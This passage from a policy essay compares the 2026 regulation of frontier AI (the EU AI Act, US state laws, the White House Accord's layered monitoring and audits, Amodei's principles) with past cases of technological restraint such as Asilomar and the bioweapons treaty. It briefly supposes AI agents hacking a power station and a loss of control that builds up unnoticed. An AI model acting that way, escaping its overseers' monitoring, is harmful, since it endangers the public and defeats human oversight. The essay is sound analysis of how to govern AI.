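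These results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI, because many of the advertisements never mentioned it. Leading the Future also backed many candidates who were likely to win anyway, so its overall success rate is hard to interpret. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation in September.

### What the law already requires

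The EU has the strongest law in force. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can order a developer to fix a model, restrict its sale or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $1 billion for Anthropic.

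The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. So the Commission can keep a dangerous model away from European customers, but it probably can't stop an American developer from using that model to build the next one.

American state laws demand less:

- **California:** since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.
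- **New York:** the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but generally allows 72 hours for reporting an incident.
- **Illinois:** the legislature passed SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking the framework it published. This makes a voluntary promise partly enforceable, but the company still writes the promise and can weaken it later. The fine is also tiny compared with the sales a frontier developer might lose by waiting.

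New York came closer to requiring restraint. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a final version that dropped this ban and mainly requires disclosure. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* had reported that she was considering a weaker law shortly after Leading the Future's first advertisements against Bores, though the timing doesn't show that the advertisements influenced her.

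### The Accord and the channel to China

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and ensures that they don't hack other systems in unintended ways.
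2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports and ensures that problems get fixed.

The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, so it gives regulators nothing to enforce. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord sets no penalty for a breach, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it has no common government-appointed auditor or single method of testing.

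The auditors assess only whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company whose controls are intended to do little could pass. The Accord also does not require a company to stop training a model while it fixes a problem. In Gan's model, more safety work without a limit on speed leads companies to race faster, which cancels part of the benefit.

The signatories agreed to develop common standards, and the Accord says its measures might eventually become law. If Congress made the audits compulsory and gave an agency the power to act on them, the Accord would have been a useful first draft of the law.

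The United States and China also agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to keep talking about AI. Amodei welcomed both steps. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power station, a quick explanation could stop China from treating it as an attack. The channel would make a crisis less dangerous without restraining either country's developers. It might also make a later agreement on limits easier, since neither government is likely to accept limits if it can't ask the other about an incident.

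### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. By 1 December they had at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the Senate's 100, according to Lau and colleagues. They will take control in January 2027 and can then hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies. Leaders of House committees have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

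Passing laws will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. Trump can also veto bills until January 2029. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House, about 31 more than the Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, about 11 more than they have. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* predicts more oversight but says comprehensive legislation may have to wait unless there is a major AI incident.

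Four federal proposals show the range of what Democrats and their allies want:

- **FRONTIER Act:** this bipartisan House bill covers developers that train very large models, and deals with risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It originally barred states from adding duties in those areas. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand.
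- **Cantwell framework:** Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate's commerce committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. She has published principles rather than a bill.
- **CLAIM Act:** Trahan's discussion draft would make developers liable when their AI causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person.
- **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act:** Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. They would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

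Bills that haven't passed by early January lapse with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats also disagree about which approach to take. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, hasn't ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work away from their own committees. Such disputes among supporters of restraint can delay it.

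Public opinion may put pressure on both parties. In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters thought companies should pause advanced AI until Congress passes relevant rules, while 32% favoured carrying on. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. But the exit poll combined the two subjects, so some of those voters may have cared about electricity bills rather than dangerous models.

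### Amodei's five principles

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law on frontier AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises them:

| Principle | What it would require | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally | Disclosure |
| Testing and auditing | Pass independent safety tests, with a government power to block unsafe models | Safeguards |
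| Embedded evaluators | Give outside assessors access like an employee's | Disclosure |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Wait 60–90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones | Delay |
| Pacing the frontier | Meet safety thresholds before developing more capable models | Delay |

Ekonomist's Turkish report *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* says an agency could extend the waiting period considerably. Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and he wants it to remain possible to sue companies that comply with the law.

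Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that such rules would entrench the largest companies. He argues that these companies can afford large legal teams, so they would help write the rules and then shut others out. He also says Amodei ignores the danger of giving officials a kill switch over AI.

Part of this objection depends on which companies a law covers. The FRONTIER Act applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, reaching that threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Most start-ups would never reach it.

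But a company trying to catch up with the leaders would reach it. If tests, audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, they would take up a tenth of a challenger's $500 million budget but only about 0.1% of Anthropic's operating costs. The waiting period could have the opposite effect. It would apply to models much more capable than earlier ones, so a leading company might have to wait while a weaker rival caught up.

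Le Pogam's worry about officials is reasonable, because the government has already punished Anthropic for refusing to give the Pentagon unlimited use of its models. Amodei's earlier proposal, from June, tried to reduce this danger by limiting the power to block models to four kinds of risk and requiring protection against political favouritism.

Regulatory capture can also produce rules that are too weak, because an agency may come to serve the companies it oversees. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so companies might continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". Anthropic's June framework would use a system to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay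 reads like a Cold War playbook*. This would help if some evaluators were careless, but not if even the best ones lacked adequate tests.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an AI law organisation, thinks Anthropic's lobbying contradicts Amodei's principles. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei has now promised that passing as much of his proposal as possible will be one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing a strong bill based on the essay and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. That would be a good test, because a company gives up nothing by endorsing principles that no legislator has turned into a bill.

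### How many measures require restraint

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Enforceable since August | Safeguards |
| California law | In force | Disclosure |
| New York law | Takes effect in January | Disclosure |
| Illinois law | Passed | Disclosure |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Safeguards |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed | Disclosure |
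| FRONTIER Act | Under revision | Disclosure |
| Cantwell framework | Principles only | Safeguards |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Payment for harm |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced | Delay |
| Amodei's principles | Outline only | Safeguards and delay |

Five of these eleven measures reach the level of safeguards or delay, but only the EU's rules are legally binding. Governments have adopted six of the eleven, and none of those six requires every developer to wait, although the European Commission could order a company to withdraw a particular model.

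Only the Sanders–Casar bill and Amodei's principles would clearly limit what a developer does with a new model before releasing it. All six adopted measures therefore allow a company to keep using its best model to build the next one, provided it makes the required reports.

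## When restraint held in other technologies

Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people don't always favour action over waiting, even when a technology promises a large gain. She lists technologies that she thinks have developed far more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and much of medicine. For instance, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. She concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought".

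Grace's broad idea of slowing down includes a general fall in AI funding, a halt to some kinds of work until they are safe, and a shift of people and money from dangerous projects to others. Such a shift could leave AI as a whole advancing just as fast.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, defines restraint more narrowly in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from use. Many of his examples are military. States began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage.

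The strictest test comes from AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. To qualify, someone must have had reason to expect a substantial gain from a technology and held back because of harm that would not directly affect them. This is close to asking whether people ever take externalities seriously at their own expense. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives these estimates for the three cases the group has investigated:

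| Technology | Value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions and local protest |
| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during Covid-19 | Ethics boards |

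These sums are large, but most of the money would have gone to society as a whole. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, calls this the biggest reason to doubt the cases. If Pfizer had finished its Covid vaccine two months earlier, it would have saved many lives without necessarily selling many more doses.

Geoengineering is a better example on this point because a large country could profit by acting alone. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that spraying sunlight-reflecting particles into the upper atmosphere would cost a country $1–10 billion a year, while a large country would gain at least tens of billions. But the worst costs of warming lie in the future, so the temptation may not have peaked. The taboo has also weakened. After the climate scientist Paul Crutzen's 2006 paper on the idea, the number of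 papers on it rose more than 20-fold within two years, according to Korzekwa.

### Forgotten cases and unprofitable ones

Lists like these can't show how common restraint is, because their compilers were looking for examples of it. Restraint is also easy to miss. Maas points out that people remember the weapons that states built, while unbuilt ones get little mention or leave no record. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. But counting every abandoned project as restraint would overstate it, because many ended for reasons unrelated to safety. Maas's list includes French hovertrains, which were abandoned because of conflicts of interest among officials, and nuclear-powered aircraft, which were expensive as well as dangerous. He finds real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion in only a few cases.

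Suppose historians know of 100 dangerous technologies, of which people built 60 and dropped 40. Restraint seems to have held 40% of the time. But if 30 of the 40 would have lost money, restraint held in only 10 of the 70 profitable cases, or 14%. If the records also omit 20 profitable technologies that people dropped for safety, the true figure is 30 out of 90, or 33%. Nobody knows the real numbers, so lists of past cases show that restraint sometimes happens but provide little evidence of how often.

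It can also be hard to tell an unprofitable technology from a restrained one. Nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to raise the cost. Companies then built fewer plants and had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply and safely. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that after 1978, no American company started and finished a nuclear plant until 2023. Nuclear power now struggles to compete on price partly because of earlier restraint. Korzekwa thinks public support for the current safety rules is gravely mistaken, so the restraint has lasted but was not necessarily wise.

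### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Mertz gave up the experiment after another scientist warned in 1971 that the bacteria might spread cancer. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how another student from the same laboratory, working with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, used bacteria to copy animal genes in 1973, and how Cohen and Boyer later secured the patents on the method. Others got the credit, and Mertz's restraint delayed the field by two years at most.

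Collective restraint worked better. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science*, an article comparing this ban with later calls to ban gene editing in human embryos, describes one kind as inserting genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that copies itself, and the other as inserting DNA from animal viruses into such DNA. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

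The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume most of the work under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976. The most dangerous experiments required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some had to use bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but the NIH paid for the vast majority of this research and could withdraw its money.

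By then there was also a chance of private profit. Stanford applied for a patent in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Several groups were soon racing to copy the gene for insulin. In 1977, scientists at the University of California admitted breaking the rules in a rat insulin experiment by using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that other scientists had become suspicious because the group finished so quickly, while a Harvard team was taking much longer on similar work. The careful team lost time, as the structural view of competition predicts.

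The Asilomar guidelines on recombinant DNA loosened within a few years, and accounts differ on why. *Scientific slop*, an article on AI and genetic research, blames mounting competition. The National Library of Medicine credits experience showing that the dangers were minimal. Both probably contributed, but the second explanation has better support. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) says that scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Asilomar therefore doesn't show whether the rules would have survived if the danger had been real and the profits large.

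Berg doubted that his method would work for later disputes, where economic interests and moral disagreements were stronger. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* makes the same point about AI, arguing that commercial rivals "rarely hold back".

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, report that private companies voluntarily followed the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA even when they took no NIH money. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, biotechnology companies and their investors welcomed the safety laws that towns around Boston passed, because the laws made the future more predictable. Companies could still sell their products after improving laboratory containment, but they may be much less willing to accept a rule that stops them from making a product.

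### Human cloning

In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Nearly 30 years later, nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. A sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never offered proof. Many countries ban human cloning, but the United States has no federal ban, and a 2005 United Nations declaration against it is not binding. Much of the restraint has therefore come from scientists' disapproval.

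Scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning people is probably possible. But the technique is unreliable, and a doctor who tried it would risk miscarriages and severe birth defects under worldwide scrutiny. Grace says much the same restraint applies to human genetic modification, which she considers economically valuable. One Chinese scientist edited babies' genes, announced it in 2018 and went to prison.

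A country or clinic would probably gain little from cloning humans. A country that cloned its best scientist would wait decades for any benefit, and a clinic would have few customers. Companies already sell cloned dogs and horses, which are profitable. The taboo on human cloning is good evidence that a taboo can last without a treaty, but weak evidence that one could hold back a product with millions of buyers.

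### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans a whole class of weapons and has 188 parties, according to Imperiale and Casadevall. The United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969, when it had nuclear weapons and less need for biological ones.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the government blamed on bad meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted only in 1992 that the programme existed.

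The Soviet Union gave up almost nothing, and nobody could force it to give up more. The treaty provides for no inspections. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts this kind of failure when each rival can't see what the other is doing.

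Imperiale and Casadevall say no state is documented to have attacked another with biological weapons since the treaty took effect. So the ban on use may have held even though the ban on development failed. A similar outcome for AI would offer little protection if the danger begins inside the developer's own computers.

### Mirror life

Most of the molecules in living things have a "handedness", like a left or right glove. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would all have the opposite handedness. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that normally limit bacterial populations might fail too. The scientists, some of whom had previously hoped to make mirror bacteria, recommended that nobody create them, and that funders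 refuse to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence shows that the bacteria would be safe.

Scientists asked for restraint on mirror bacteria unusually early, when they thought that building one was at least a decade away. Companies would lose little by complying, because they can make individual mirror molecules for medicines by ordinary chemistry. No law enforces the request, and it has lasted only two years, during which probably nobody could have built a mirror bacterium anyway. The case shows that scientists will give up an ambition of their own while it is still distant. The same request would be harder to accept if half-finished mirror bacteria were already earning billions.

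Maas says past restraint was easier when a technology required years of uncertain work with no profitable product along the way. AI companies, by contrast, sell each new model while developing the next.

### Why aircraft makers pay for safety

Aircraft makers spend heavily on safety despite intense competition, because several institutions make carelessness expensive. For example, a regulator must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. Every manufacturer faces this requirement, so one that waits for certification doesn't lose sales to a rival that skipped it.

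After a plane crash, investigators who are separate from the regulator work out the cause and publish it. In the United States, they can't fine anyone, which makes it easier for companies and pilots to cooperate. The regulator can then order every airline that flies the same model to fix the problem. Victims' families can sue the airline and the manufacturer. The victims are easy to identify, and there is usually wreckage to show what went wrong.

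The Boeing 737 MAX shows how competition can weaken this system. Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320 in 2010, and Boeing responded the next year by fitting larger engines to the 737. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down by itself, based on readings from a single sensor. Airlines wanted to avoid expensive retraining, and Boeing had promised one customer $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed simulator training. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual.

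The US regulator had delegated much of its checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about the plane's software. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, before the United States did. American regulators then kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing paid $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge and lost much more from cancelled orders and delays.

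A gatekeeper can fail if it depends on the company it oversees for both staff and information. Aviation recovered because other regulators could act independently, and because there was time after each crash to fix the remaining aircraft. An AI disaster on the scale Amodei fears might not leave time to fix other systems.

### What medicine sellers spend before they can sell

A company that wants to sell a new medicine usually has to test it on people first. Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen estimated in *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2016) that companies spent $1,395 million per approved new drug, including spending on drugs that failed. Human trials accounted for $965 million of this, or 69%. The share falls to 57% if the total also includes the return that investors could have earned elsewhere, because laboratory work happens earlier and ties up their money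 for longer.

These shares overstate what safety costs, since trials also show whether a drug works, and companies would run some of them anyway to convince doctors. But the shares are still far above the 6% of research computing that Anthropic said went to safety. A drug company can't earn anything from a medicine until its trials are finished, so it has to spend on them to compete. An AI company that spends more on safety than the law requires may release its products later than its competitors.

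Drug regulation also covers part of development. In the United States, a company needs clearance before it first gives an experimental drug to people, years before it can sell the drug. A similar rule for AI would apply before a developer used a new model internally.

Drug regulation became strict after disasters. The United States first required proof of safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. In 1962 it began to require proof that drugs worked, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an American official, had refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence.

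Korzekwa suggests that such caution lasts because regulators get blamed for approving something harmful, but get little credit for approving something good and little blame for blocking it. An AI regulator might face different pressure, because politicians could blame it for letting China get ahead.

### When restraint lasts

The table compares these cases with frontier AI.

| | Recombinant DNA | Human cloning | Soviet biological weapons | Mirror life | Airliners | Medicines | Frontier AI |
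|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of actors** | Dozens of laboratories | Many possible clinics | One state, with a few rivals | A few laboratories | Two main makers of large jets | Hundreds of companies | A handful, because training is so expensive |
| **Private prize** | Small, then large | Small | Military advantage | Little so far | Large | Large | Very large, because each new model can earn billions |
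| **Visibility of violations** | Partial | High if anyone announces a birth | Low | Partial | High after a crash | Fairly high before sale | Low, because developers can use models in private |
| **Speed of harm** | Unknown | Months to years | Days after a leak | Possibly fast and irreversible | Immediate | Days to years | Varied, because hacking takes days but loss of control could build up unnoticed |
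| **Gatekeeper** | Mainly the NIH | Law in many countries | None | Some funders | Aviation regulators | Drug regulators | Weak, because few laws apply before release |
| **Did restraint hold?** | For seven months, then as safety rules | Yes, so far | No | Too early to say | Mostly, but not for the 737 MAX | Mostly | In short delays |

The number of actors explains little by itself, since hundreds of drug companies obey a regulator while a single state broke the weapons treaty. Restraint can also hold when the prize is large, as it has with aircraft and medicines, but in both industries a regulator controls the company's access to revenue. Without that control, restraint held mainly when the prize was small or still far away. Six cases can't establish a rule, but comparing the insulin race with the sale of medicines is more informative than any count, because both involved the same kind of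 business and the rules held better where a regulator controlled the revenue.

By this comparison, AI today looks more like the insulin race than like mirror life or medicines. The rewards are already large, and outsiders can rarely see what a developer does before release. Korzekwa points out that a half-built nuclear plant is easy to recognise, while a data centre training an AI may look the same as one updating a search engine. He also notes that past rules could work despite some failures, because two nuclear plants are only about twice as dangerous as one. A rule on AI might fail even if almost everybody obeyed it, if a single system could endanger everyone.

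Other features of AI make a gatekeeper easier to create. AI Impacts argues that governments could work through the few companies that supply advanced chips. It also finds that when one country heavily restricts a field of research, the work rarely moves abroad intact, because the skills, money and suppliers are hard to rebuild elsewhere. That may be less true of AI, where people can work remotely and several countries already have strong developers.

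Most of AI Impacts' historical evidence is for pauses of about 50 years. That is little help in judging whether anyone could hold back AI for 1,000 years, but pacing would need only a few years. Starting to slow AI may be harder than keeping it slow, because nuclear regulators could stop a plant before it earned anything, whereas an AI regulator would have to slow companies that already have billions of dollars in sales and customers who depend on them.
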